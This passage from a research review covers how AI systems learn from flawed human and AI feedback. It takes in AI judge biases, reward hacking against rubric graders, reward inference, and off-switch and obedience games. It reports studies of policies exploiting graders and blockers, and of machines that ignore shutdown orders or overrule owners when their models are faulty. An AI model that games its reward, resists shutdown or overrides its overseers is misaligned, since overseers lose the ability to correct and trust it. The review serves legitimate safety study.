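Q-learning still learns that going outside is worthwhile, because it updates its estimates using the best action available in the next situation, even if an interruption forced a different one. Sarsa uses the action the robot took, including forced shutdowns, so it learns to avoid places where people interrupt it. Orseau and Armstrong fixed this in Sarsa by having it use an action drawn from the robot's uninterrupted policy. They left open whether the same can be done for algorithms that adjust a policy directly, a family that includes those commonly used to train language models.

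The guarantee holds only in the long run, and only if the robot keeps trying every action in every situation. A stop button that always worked could prevent this exploration, so the robot has to ignore the button occasionally, though less and less often as training goes on. Ignoring it at all is hard to accept if the button is there to block catastrophic actions.

Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the reward function is already correct, so the robot loses nothing by ignoring interruptions. That makes sense when someone stops the robot because of rain. But if someone stops it because it is about to damage something that its reward function doesn't cover, the interruption may be the only evidence that the action was wrong. Under Jeon and colleagues' formula, the same button press would count as evidence that the person preferred the robot to stop. The button press alone doesn't show which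 interpretation is right.

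## Do AI feedback and automatic checks avoid these failures?

One possible remedy for errors that people introduce into training is to have a model judge outputs instead, which is known as AI feedback, or to have a program score them, as unit tests do for code and a proof checker does for mathematics. Shapira and colleagues, who attribute sycophancy to raters' preferences, argue from their result that supervision by explicit rules or by models could avoid inheriting those preferences.

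AI feedback and automatic checks have real advantages over human raters. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, had five language models from 2026 judge pairs of answers, at a cost of 0.03 to 0.73 US cents per verdict. Given the same everyday question twice, the models repeated their verdicts 91% to 98% of the time. A proof checker is more consistent still, and flattery can't make it accept a wrong proof. But the amplification theorem applies to any reward that favours agreement, whatever its source, so replacing raters helps only if the new rewards are better.

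### Constitutional AI

Crowdworkers rewarded Anthropic's early assistant for evasive answers to harmful requests, so it often refused to discuss controversial questions. After one objectionable request, it could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced the human labels for harmlessness with about ten written principles.

1. A model trained only to be helpful answers requests designed to draw out harmful replies. Asked how to hack into a neighbour's wifi, for example, it recommends an app.
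2. The software asks the model to criticise its reply under a principle picked at random, then to rewrite the reply. It can repeat this step several times.
3. Training on the rewritten replies produces a new model, which writes two answers to each harmful request.
4. A model chooses the better answer under one of the principles, as in a multiple-choice test.
5. These choices, together with human choices about helpfulness, train a reward model. Reinforcement learning then proceeds as in RLHF.

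Crowdworkers judged the resulting models less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than models trained on human labels for harm. But these crowdworkers had instructions to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, whereas the people who supplied the old labels had rewarded evasion. Some of the gain may therefore have come from clearer instructions rather than from AI feedback, and Anthropic could have given human raters clearer instructions too.

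*Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) reviews a later comparison by Lee and colleagues, in which AI feedback performed about as well as human feedback overall and better on harmlessness. Human evaluators scored the harmlessness test, so it couldn't detect answers that merely look right to people.

Constitutional AI also leaves people with considerable influence. People wrote the principles, which Bai and colleagues say they chose in a "fairly ad hoc" way, and supplied the labels for helpfulness. The process also started from a model already trained on human feedback. The principles are easier to inspect than tens of thousands of labels, which nobody could read and summarize.

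People also wrote much of the text that judging models learn from in pretraining. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had reward models score every word in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", and one built on Meta's Llama to versions of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preferences. The pretrained models already showed this difference before that training. The choice of judging model therefore partly determines which values guide its judgments.

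Lambert writes in *Preference Data* that the balance of human and AI preferences behind the latest models is unknown, and that many newer teams use AI feedback to avoid the cost of collecting human data. Anthropic still hires people to choose preferred responses, while models made those choices for OLMo 3 and Tülu 3.

### Consistent mistakes

A simple equation in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates what a judge's score contains:

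$$J(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + B(y) + \varepsilon$$

Here r_true is the real quality of answer y, B is the judge's systematic error and ε is its random error. AI judges have a small ε, so their verdicts are consistent. The 2025 review describes human feedback as noisy but low in bias and AI feedback as the reverse. This understates human bias, given how raters respond to length and confidence, but the distinction between noise and bias matters when a team tries to improve its labels by collecting more of them.

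Suppose each rater is wrong on 30% of questions, independently of the others, while an AI judge is wrong on 15% and always on the same ones. A majority vote of five raters would be wrong 16% of the time, and a majority vote of eleven would be wrong 8% of the time. Asking the AI judge eleven times would still give a 15% error rate. Real raters share some of their mistakes, so adding raters would reduce errors by less than this.

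Using a second AI judge may not help much either. Lukassen and colleagues added irrelevant cues to answers and counted how many verdicts changed, subtracting the changes that occurred when they only repeated the question. They also tested eight cheaper models that return only a probability for each option. Across prompts, the chance of a changed verdict correlated at 0.95 between these models and the other judges, so the same prompts tended to mislead both.

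The order of the answers barely affects newer AI judges. Swapping it changed at most 6% of verdicts from the 2026 language models, compared with 37% and 21% for two older ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured padded answers, but all five newer models mark them down, even when the padded answer is better. Emotional wording and invented citations affected the newer models as much as before. On questions with definite answers, the five models picked the better response 94% to 98% of the time without added cues and 77% to 84% with them. Some of this drop may not be error, because an emotional rewrite may also make an answer less clear, and distrusting a made-up citation can be sensible.

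*Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost no length bias in 21 AI judges on one benchmark, but their accuracy varied widely on a harder one. Their agreement with the correct verdicts, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.31 for GPT-4o to 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.6. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) reports that models judging images and text tended to score their own outputs higher, a bias that doesn't arise with hired raters, who aren't scoring their own work.

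Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, gave people and AI judges similar tests of whether they would stand by a choice. Fifty people picked the better of two answers and then explained their choice, but on some questions they were shown the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it. They failed to notice 91% of these swaps. Nine of 15 AI judges almost always objected when told calmly that they had chosen the other answer. But under explicit pressure to change a correctly reported choice, the typical AI judge did so 91% of the time. Ordinary labelling doesn't include this pressure, but an answer written to persuade the judge might.

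### Training against an AI judge

The tests above used fixed sets of answers, but a policy in training can learn to exploit a judge's errors. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues studied this at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions. Each question had a rubric, or list of criteria, and an AI grader decided which criteria each answer met. Three stronger models then checked the grader's decisions.

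At intervals during training, the researchers measured what share of the criteria the policy had newly earned credit for were rejected by all three stronger models. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With a better grader, GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't rise. Both graders made the same kinds of mistake, giving full credit when an answer met half of a two-part criterion, only implied a claim, or was on roughly the right topic.

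The widening gap is good evidence of exploitation. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) explains that a judge with a fixed bias is wrong by a constant amount, so the bias can't make its scores drift away from a stronger judge's during training. Results on an outside medical benchmark also suggest exploitation. The policy trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong grader was still improving.

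Even with the strong grader, answers became more complete but less accurate, relevant and concise after training. Judges using the rubrics preferred the trained model, but judges asked for an overall opinion preferred the model from before training. In these datasets, every criterion added points for something an answer contained. Suppose a rubric has ten equal criteria. A short answer that meets six and contains no errors scores 0.6, while a long one that meets eight and adds three false statements scores 0.8. A more accurate grader would not fix this, because both scores follow the rubric correctly.

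An AI grader can also learn sycophancy from its instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write rubrics for 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that avoid contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". The team trained copies of a small Llama model on these rubrics, and other copies on rubrics for the opposite of each value.

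After 1,000 steps, the copies trained to show the values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for the others. The difference appeared in all 20 pairs and grew throughout training, but it is small. The researchers had also chosen values that were likely to increase inappropriate agreement, and with randomly chosen values the effect went in both directions. So the experiment shows that AI feedback can add sycophancy without biased raters, but not how often this happens in practice.

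### Corrections that the judge overlooked

If users know things that an AI judge doesn't, replacing their feedback loses information. The September 2026 study by Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested this using good answers from OpenAI's o3 model to 500 difficult questions, mostly about programming, mathematics and logic. Gemini 3 Flash made four faulty versions of each answer by reversing a cause and its effect, leaving out a crucial detail, swapping a name or number, or inverting a piece of logic. In one example, a command to delete inactive accounts became a command to delete every account.

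The same model wrote a short, casual complaint about each fault, as a user might. In separate prompts, a model revised each faulty answer once with the complaint and once without it. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared the two revisions without seeing the complaint. The team repeated the experiment with 1,000 complaints from real conversations. The last column below covers only cases where the revision made with the complaint fixed the fault and the revision made without it didn't.

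| Faults and reviser | Fixed without complaint → with it | Judge preferred revision without complaint | Judge preferred revision with complaint | Judge chose the only fixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted, Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% → 95.6% | 37.8% | 27.2% | 54.6% |
| Planted, Qwen3-8B | 49.2% → 80.8% | 34.3% | 51.2% | 80.8% |
| Real, Gemini 3 Flash | 70% → 89% | 55.4% | 32.5% | 34.0% |
| Real, Qwen3-8B | 26% → 53% | 51.8% | 35.0% | 54.0% |

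(The paper's text gives slightly lower fix rates for Qwen3-8B on planted faults than its tables, which are used here.)

Complaints helped in every setting, but in three of the four the judge preferred the revisions made without them. Sometimes that was reasonable, since both revisions might have fixed the fault and the one made without the complaint might have been better written. The last column excludes those cases by including only pairs in which exactly one revision fixed the fault. With real complaints and the stronger reviser, the judge picked the fixed answer in about a third of these pairs.

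When the planted faults were the only difference, the judge preferred the original answer to the faulty version at least 96% of the time. Revisions also change wording and layout, and those made without a complaint contained more style changes, which the judge seems to have rewarded.

The judge also did better with Qwen3-8B's revisions of planted faults, probably because it was much more capable than Qwen3-8B. The judge easily recognised faults that the weaker model couldn't fix. If this holds in training, AI feedback will be least reliable for the strongest models, which have no stronger model to judge them.

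Don-Yehiya and colleagues didn't train anything on these verdicts. A model also decided whether each fault was fixed. People who checked a sample of those decisions agreed well with the model on planted faults but poorly on real complaints, so the figures for real conversations are much less certain.

### Tests and proof checkers

An automatic check, where available, avoids all of these judgments. Shapira and colleagues argue that if a reward from unit tests or a proof checker still favours bad outputs, someone specified the check wrongly. They are right, but the same is true of Biyik's cylinder robot, because his three conditions were also an automatic check.

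Unit tests have the same weakness because they cover only some inputs. A program that is right on 90% of inputs will pass two randomly chosen tests 81% of the time, but 34 such tests only 3% of the time. A program that is right on 99% of inputs will pass all 34 about 71% of the time. A program that recognises the test inputs and returns stored answers will pass regardless of the number of tests.

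In Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, rewarding a model for passing two easy tests led people to approve more wrong programs. The effect was much smaller when the model was rewarded for writing correct programs. This is the best evidence here that a more complete check reduces an added failure, and it also shows that automatic checks can be incomplete.

A proof checker covers every step of a proof, so it doesn't have this gap. But it confirms only that the proof establishes the given formal statement, and someone still has to check that the statement means what they intended. If a person accidentally writes a theorem about prime numbers divisible by 4, of which there are none, almost any conclusion about them has a valid proof.

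A response can also pass an automatic check and still be bad in ways the check doesn't measure. Lambert gives the example of asking for a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with "g". "Goldfish. Goldfish. Goldfish." would pass a program that checks only the first letters. Such gaps may also explain why solutions became harder to follow in the work on prover-verifier games, and why OLMo 3 agreed more with users' opinions after training on automatic checks.

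The table below compares the three sources of feedback. Few of the experiments changed only the source of feedback, so most cells draw on separate studies of different models and tasks.

| Failure | Human feedback | AI feedback | Automatic checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs that only look right | Occurs: Wen and colleagues' readers approved more wrong answers after training | Persists: a model supplied the training ratings in Liang and colleagues' shopping simulations, and true value still fell | Changes form: outputs exploit untested cases. Wen and colleagues' controlled comparison found much less misleading with true correctness as the reward |
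| Random mistakes | Occurs: Ibarz and colleagues' contractors were wrong 5% to 10% of the time | Mostly disappears: Lukassen and colleagues found 91% to 98% of verdicts repeated on everyday questions | Disappears if the check always gives the same result |
| Bias towards length, tone or confidence | Occurs: training on raters' choices doubled answer length in Singhal and colleagues' experiment | Changes form: newer judges punish padding but still react to tone. No controlled comparison of models trained on each source | Disappears for features the check ignores, though readability can suffer |
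| Exploiting errors in the reward | Occurs: Ibarz and colleagues' policies found loopholes in frozen reward models | Persists: Mahmoud and colleagues found less of it with a stronger grader | Persists: Biyik's robot met all its conditions without grasping |
| Sycophancy | Occurs: raters favoured answers that matched users' beliefs in Sharma and colleagues' data | Persists: Bhattacharjee and colleagues produced a small increase with AI-written rubrics. No controlled comparison with human raters | Should disappear where the check covers the disputed fact, but can grow elsewhere, as in OLMo 3. No controlled comparison |
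| Targeting susceptible users | Occurs with simulated users in Williams and colleagues' experiments | Unknown: an AI veto made some of the manipulation subtler. No controlled comparison | Should disappear if the check ignores approval. No controlled comparison |
| Missing recoveries in demonstrations | Occurs: Ross and colleagues' cloned kart kept leaving the track | Persists with a program as demonstrator: their cloned Mario got stuck at obstacles | Should shrink if training penalises each failure. No controlled comparison |
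| Misread praise and corrections | Occurs: learners collected praise without reaching the goal in Ho and colleagues' grid | Unknown: no controlled comparison | Disappeared in Ho and colleagues' grid, where a simple written reward taught all six algorithms |

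## Can a learner allow for its teachers' mistakes?

A learner could correct for people's errors if it had information about how they err. If raters unknowingly add 1.5 points to any long answer, as in the earlier example, the software could subtract that bonus. It wouldn't need the exact figure. The long wrong answer led the short correct one by only half a point, so subtracting anything more than that would put the correct answer first.

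But a learner can't tell from the raters' choices that the bonus is a mistake. Unbiased raters who really value length at 1.5 points would make the same choices, and for them training should reward length.

### One cup of tea, three explanations

Inverse reinforcement learning methods infer a person's reward function from their behaviour. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) model a person as two parts, a reward function R, which is what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. The learner sees only the resulting behaviour, π = p(R), and has to recover R.

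Suppose someone who is offered tea or coffee always takes tea.

| What they want | How they choose | What a helper should bring |
|---|---|---|
| Tea | Pick whatever they want most | Tea |
| Coffee | Pick whatever they want least | Coffee |
| Neither in particular | Say "tea" whatever the options are worth | Either |

All three explanations predict tea every time. Any reward function fits, because there is always some planner that would turn it into the observed behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learner already knows what the person would do in every situation, so further watching can't help. Whatever the helper does, some reward function that fits the behaviour would make the helper's loss at least half of the worst possible loss.

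When many explanations fit, a common response is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and found that it doesn't pick out the right one. One reason is that reversing both parts changes nothing. Define −p as the planner that treats any reward the way p treats its opposite. Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R)$$

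and two minus signs add almost nothing to the length of a program. A person who wants tea is therefore about as simple as one who wants the opposite and does everything backwards.

The other reason is that the empty explanations are among the shortest. Any explanation of what someone does can be run as a program that reproduces their behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for that behaviour alone. The explanation "they do these things and want nothing" adds only a line or two to that program. A realistic explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify the strength of every bias. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that realistic explanations are longer but don't prove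 it. The problem with minus signs doesn't depend on that claim, although both results assume a programming language in which such simple operations are short to write.

People can still guess what others want, and they often agree about it, so they must share assumptions that didn't come from observing behaviour. The Bradley–Terry rule assumes, for example, that people choose the better option more often, which rules out a person who consistently chooses the worse one.

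Economists have the same problem. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that researchers can't identify rewards and beliefs from choices alone. But if they assume that a tennis server wants to win the game, for instance, they can estimate what the server believes. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes learning how people behave from cases where the reward is known. A team could tell people what to aim for, record how they miss, and use those records to interpret people whose aims are unknown. This works only if people make the same kinds of mistakes when they pursue their own aims.

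Information about how someone decides could also help. In Armstrong and Mindermann's poker example, Alice has a strong hand and calls. She may want money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have judged from his confidence that his hand is better. She calls in both cases, so a learner can't tell from the call alone which she wants, but her reasoning could help. To use it, the learner would have to know which of her thoughts were about the cards and which were about Bob, and that is hard to read from a brain.

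Experiments can expose some biases. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) modelled a user who repeatedly chooses between options that succeed or fail, and who sometimes misperceives the result. If the user sees a fifth of failures as successes, an option that works half the time seems to work 60% of the time. The user then behaves exactly like an unbiased person whose option really works 60% of the time, so an observer who sees only their choices can only guess which of the two they are watching.

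Confirmation bias is easier to detect. A user with this bias discounts failures of an option they already believe in, so the observer can make that option fail repeatedly and see whether the user gives up on it, as an unbiased user eventually would. But the test requires a user who starts out confident in the option, can fail for fixed biases like the one above, and involves deliberately making things go wrong for someone.

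### What mistakes can reveal

A person's mistakes can be useful evidence if the learner has the right model of that person. A perfectly rational person picks the better of two options every time, whether it is better by 1 point or by 3. Someone whose choices follow the Bradley–Terry rule picks it 73% of the time in the first case and 95% in the second, so a learner can infer how strongly they prefer it from how often they err.

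Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found the same with systematic errors. They simulated people who were short-sighted, over-optimistic or believed they controlled random events, among other biases, and had a learner infer their rewards. In one test, a driver had to merge into traffic. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way however much they cared about speed. Drivers who planned only three or five steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. There were four possible rewards, so a guess would give the true one a probability of 25%. The learner typically gave it about 50% after watching drivers who planned three steps ahead, 44% for five steps, and 25% for seven, so it learned almost nothing from the most competent drivers.

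In small random worlds, every bias except a distorted sense of gains and losses was, at some strength, more informative than perfect rationality, given enough data. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes a related limit on learning from rational people. When the same action is best under two goals, seeing someone take it can leave the learner permanently unsure which goal that person has.

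These gains depend on the learner having the right model of people's mistakes. Chan and colleagues found that a learner that treated biased people as rational apart from random error could do worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its initial guess. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because they don't consider a larger one further away. The learner concludes that the small reward is nearly as good as the large one. A learner that knew the type of bias often did better than one that assumed only random error, even if it had the strength of the bias wrong.

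Chan and colleagues simulated every person in the study and gave each a single bias, written as a formula. They explain that to score the learner's guesses about real people, they would have needed to know those people's true rewards, and finding those would have required assumptions about the people's biases. So their results show how much a correct model of a person's bias helps the learner, but they don't show how to get such a model.

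### How wrong can the model be?

No model of a person will be exactly right. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that a small error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred reward. In its example, someone picks a number between 0 and 1, and the learner has to infer whether they like high or low numbers. It sees them pick 1 and infers high. In fact they like low numbers but greatly overvalue a narrow range of numbers next to 1. That range can be arbitrarily narrow, so the learner's model can match the person's behaviour almost perfectly and still get the reward about as wrong as possible.

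This counterexample is contrived, because the person's bias applies to exactly the action that the learner happened to see. Hong and colleagues also proved a more hopeful result. Write θ* for the numbers that describe the true reward and θ̂ for the learner's estimate. Let D be the difference between the person's real behaviour and the model's predictions, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence and averaged over the situations the person gets into. Then, on average over the data the person might produce,

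$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\hat\theta - \theta^*\rVert^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\,D$$

where c is larger when behaviour depends more sharply on the reward. If c is 1 and D is 0.02, the average squared error is at most 0.04, so a typical error is at most about 0.2. Halving that limit takes a model with a quarter of the divergence.

The guarantee needs a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, as a reward changes in one direction, an action that has started to become less likely can't become more likely again. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because the chocolate gets better. Many natural biases seem to satisfy this condition, but Hong and colleagues found a simple nine-square grid that violates it, where going up is the best move when a reward is low or high but not when it is in between.

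Hong and colleagues also tested the idea on ten volunteers, who tried to land a simulated spacecraft while the learner inferred where the landing pad was. The volunteers tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so a learner that took them for expert pilots would misplace the pad. The researchers trained a policy to copy the volunteers, and as they gradually mixed it into the learner's model, the learner's error shrank steadily. But each step took the model directly towards the behaviour it was supposed to match, whereas real research on human behaviour can improve a model in one respect and make it worse in another.

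*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that none of the three standard models of human behaviour is robust to arbitrary small departures from it. This does not contradict the hopeful result, which excludes some departures by assumption. An earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), gives a reason to prefer one standard model over another. Assuming that people are perfectly rational is not robust to any modelling error, while assuming that they are rational with random error is robust to many kinds.

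Hong and colleagues also assume that a learner with the right model could identify the true reward, so their work doesn't resolve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem.

### The off switch

If a machine might have inferred the wrong goal, people need to be able to stop it. Yet a machine that maximises almost any fixed goal has a reason to prevent this, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) studied when a machine would do better by leaving its off switch alone.

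In their game, the machine is trying to do what its owner wants but is unsure what that is. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the owner switch it off. Suppose it is considering deleting a folder that looks unused. It estimates an 80% chance that the deletion would gain the owner 10 points and a 20% chance that it would lose them 10. Acting immediately is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 points on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the owner always makes the right decision, proposing the deletion is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, because the owner blocks every bad one. The machine therefore gains 2 points on average by letting the owner switch it off.

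Now suppose the owner makes the wrong decision with probability e. Write p for the chance that the action is good, g for its value if it is good, and ℓ for its cost if it is bad. As long as acting is better than doing nothing, the advantage of asking is

$$\Delta = (1-p)\,\ell\,(1-e) - p\,g\,e$$

The first term is the harm that the owner prevents and the second is the benefit that they block by mistake.

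| Chance that deletion is good | Cost if it is bad | Value of acting at once | Value of asking an owner who is wrong 10% of the time | Asking is better if the owner is wrong less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10 | 6 | 7 | 20% of the time |
| 95% | 10 | 9 | 8.5 | 5% |
| 95% | 100 | 4.5 | 8.05 | 34% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 | Never |

When the two stakes are equal, the machine has a reason to defer only if the owner is less likely to be wrong than the machine thinks its own action is. A machine that is certain has no reason to defer to anyone who ever makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this is sometimes right. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the toddler an off switch. If the possible harm is larger, deferring is worthwhile even when the owner is fairly unreliable.

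The simplest way to make a machine defer would be to make it less certain, but a machine that is less certain than its evidence justifies is less useful to its owner. The loss grows with the number of actions it has to choose from.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) later solved the game for any beliefs and any pattern of human error. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) confirmed that uncertainty about what the owner wants is still necessary when the owner's reasoning is limited. But *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) found that if the owner sees less than the machine does, the best strategy sometimes involves avoiding shutdown, even when the owner is perfectly rational. The original game also assumes that the owner's decision is the machine's only source of information about what the owner wants.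 With another source, the machine might do better to disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

### Obeying and second-guessing

The off switch can only stop an action. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) considers a robot that receives an order at every step and can follow it or do something else. One kind of robot always obeys, while another infers what the person wants from all the orders so far and does whatever would serve that best.

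With a correct model of the person, the second robot does as well on average as the obedient one if the person is perfectly rational, and better otherwise. The obedient robot carries out every mistaken order, while the second can use 50 sensible orders to recognise that the 51st was a mistake. In simulations with ten possible actions, the second robot obeyed less and less as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best for the person. It eventually gained more by disobeying people who made more mistakes, but it also took longer to learn from their orders.

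This reverses if the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about. Suppose a delivery robot can take a fast, medium or slow corridor. Its model of the owner's preferences includes only speed, but the owner orders it to take the medium corridor because the other two have wet floors. Someone who cared only about speed might want the fastest corridor, or possibly the slowest, but never the medium one. The robot therefore treats the order as a mistake and ignores it, however often the owner repeats it. In Milli and colleagues' simulations, robots with missing features obeyed less than they should have, and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with extra, irrelevant features were more obedient, and still did better than the robot that always obeyed.

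Milli and colleagues suggest a check. The robot obeys roughly the first ten orders and records how often its inference method, given each order alone, would have chosen the action the person ordered. With the method they recommend, the choice should nearly always match the order if the model includes everything relevant. If the two often differ, the robot keeps obeying. In simulation, the check improved results when features were missing and did little harm when none were. It detects only gaps that show up in those first orders, so it could miss a wet floor that appears in the second week.

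### Why defer to someone who makes mistakes?

A machine with a faulty model can also lose its reason to accept being switched off. In an example from Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), a machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 point and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 points or −50, depending on what the owner values. One machine in ten has a sign error in its code, which makes the −50 look like a large gain. In 5% of cases, the machine has the error and the risky action is harmful. It takes the action anyway and ignores the order to stop, because nothing it can learn from the order changes which action its faulty formula scores higher. These cases lower the average score across all cases by 2.5 points, which is more than the other cases can add.

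Carey then has the programmers make the machine obey a shutdown order whatever its calculations recommend. The owner now gets 1 point from each working machine and 0 from each faulty one, an average of 0.9. The machine's model is no better, but the owner no longer depends on it. The protection fails if the machine can find a route around the point where the owner could stop it, and Carey didn't find a satisfactory way to remove the incentive to look for one. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) also builds in deference, and shows that a small set of built-in values guarantees it in a one-step version of the game.

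The case for deferring is that wrongly overruling the owner can do much more harm than wrongly deferring. Suppose that overruling gains 1 point when the machine's model is right and loses 50 when it is wrong. Overruling is then better on average only if the model is wrong less than about 2% of the time. The machine's confidence can't show whether the model is that reliable, since Carey's faulty machines were as confident in their formula as the working ones. Deferring will waste some good decisions, but that loss is small and predictable compared with the one it guards against. Milli and colleagues similarly want robots to err on the side of obedience until the models are much better, though in the long run they want robots that judge when to obey.

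The argument is stronger for orders to stop than for orders to act. A machine that stops usually loses only the value of what it was doing, while one that carries out a harmful order does harm. Stopping can also be dangerous, for example for a car in the fast lane of a motorway, so the designers have to decide in advance what the car should do when someone presses the stop switch.

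## When does a person in the training loop make the system safer?

People who make mistakes can still make a system safer, as long as they prevent more harm than they add. Let u₀ be the share of outputs that would be unsafe without human input, u₁ the share that are unsafe after training with it, and m the share of those unsafe outputs that reviewers miss. Human input reduces the number of unsafe outputs that reach users if

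$$u_1\, m < u_0$$

Suppose a system produces 10,000 outputs, 500 of them unsafe, and reviewers miss 20% of the unsafe ones, so 100 get through. If the developers then train the system to earn the reviewers' approval, it learns to produce whatever they like, including more unsafe outputs that look safe.

| | Unsafe outputs | Share missed | Caught | Reach users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No people | 500 | – | 0 | 500 |
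| Reviewers check outputs | 500 | 20% | 400 | 100 |
| Same reviewers, after training on their approval | 1,000 | 65% | 350 | 650 |

In the last row, users get more unsafe outputs than they would with no reviewers. But the reviewers catch 350, down from 400, so anyone who tracks only the number caught will think the system has become safer. With 1,000 unsafe outputs, the reviewers would have to catch more than half to match the result without reviewers.

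If training doesn't increase the number of unsafe outputs, reviewers pass this test by catching even one. A developer who already has reviewers should therefore also ask whether to train on their judgments or only have them check outputs. In Wen and colleagues' reading experiment, training on approval barely changed how many answers were wrong but made people miss more of the wrong ones. Their checking was still better than none because they caught some.

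Reviewers also rarely see every output. If they check one output in ten and miss 20% of the unsafe ones they check, they miss 92% of all unsafe outputs. If nobody reviews outputs after release, the miss rate m is 100%, and the system is safer only if training made unsafe outputs rarer.

The test does not measure how bad each output is. Training that removes 400 rude replies and adds ten pieces of dangerous medical advice would pass, but could still do more harm than it prevents. The test also leaves out good outputs that reviewers block by mistake. If reviewers wrongly rejected 5% of the 9,500 safe outputs in the first example, they would block 475. Reviewers also have to be paid, and the delay while they decide can be dangerous if the system is driving a car.

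### Feedback that keeps up with the policy

In a Pong experiment by Christiano and colleagues, when feedback stopped early, the policy learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies. Feedback throughout training prevented this. A program supplied the feedback in that test, so the result shows that timing matters but is little evidence about human judgment.

Continuing feedback needn't take much more of people's time. The team asked questions at a rate inversely proportional to the training already done, so each doubling of the training time added roughly the same number of questions. They estimated that 5,000 answers took about five hours and would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computing.

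### Blocking catastrophes

A person can also stop a dangerous action before it happens. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested this in three Atari games. Two of the researchers watched every frame of a slowed-down game for about four and a half hours. Whenever the policy was about to do something they had defined as catastrophic, they replaced the action with a safe one and penalized the policy. They then trained a classifier, the Blocker, to imitate their decisions, and it took over for another 12 to 24 hours at normal speed.

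| Game | Catastrophe | Result with blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | Shooting the player's own barriers | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | Losing a life on the first level | Deaths fell from 50 to 1 per 10,000 frames |

Without oversight, policies caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Penalties without blocking reduced the number greatly but never to zero. In Pong, the policy would learn to avoid the forbidden zone, stop encountering it in training, and then lose what it had learned. Even after it had mastered the game, its probability of making a catastrophic move varied between one in a billion and 30%. It stopped attempting these moves completely only when the researchers froze the policy and removed the randomness from its choices. The Blocker therefore had to stay in place even after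 training appeared to have worked.

This protection can fail, as it did in Road Runner. A player who dies at the right moment on the first level can repeat part of it, and earns more points that way than on the harder second level. An early version of the Blocker prevented the usual form of this trick, but after 16 million frames the policy found another way to do it, by going to the top right corner of the screen and waiting for the Coyote to kill it. Deaths then became almost as frequent as they were without oversight.

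The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mislabeled frames among the 20,000 they had used to train the Blocker. Retraining on the corrected labels cut the average death rate from 20 to 1 per 10,000 frames. So a few human labeling errors had left a gap in the Blocker that the policy eventually learned to exploit, much as Ibarz and colleagues' policies learned to exploit loopholes in frozen reward models.

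The main obstacle to wider use was people's time. Saunders and colleagues estimated it as

$$C = t \times \rho \times N$$

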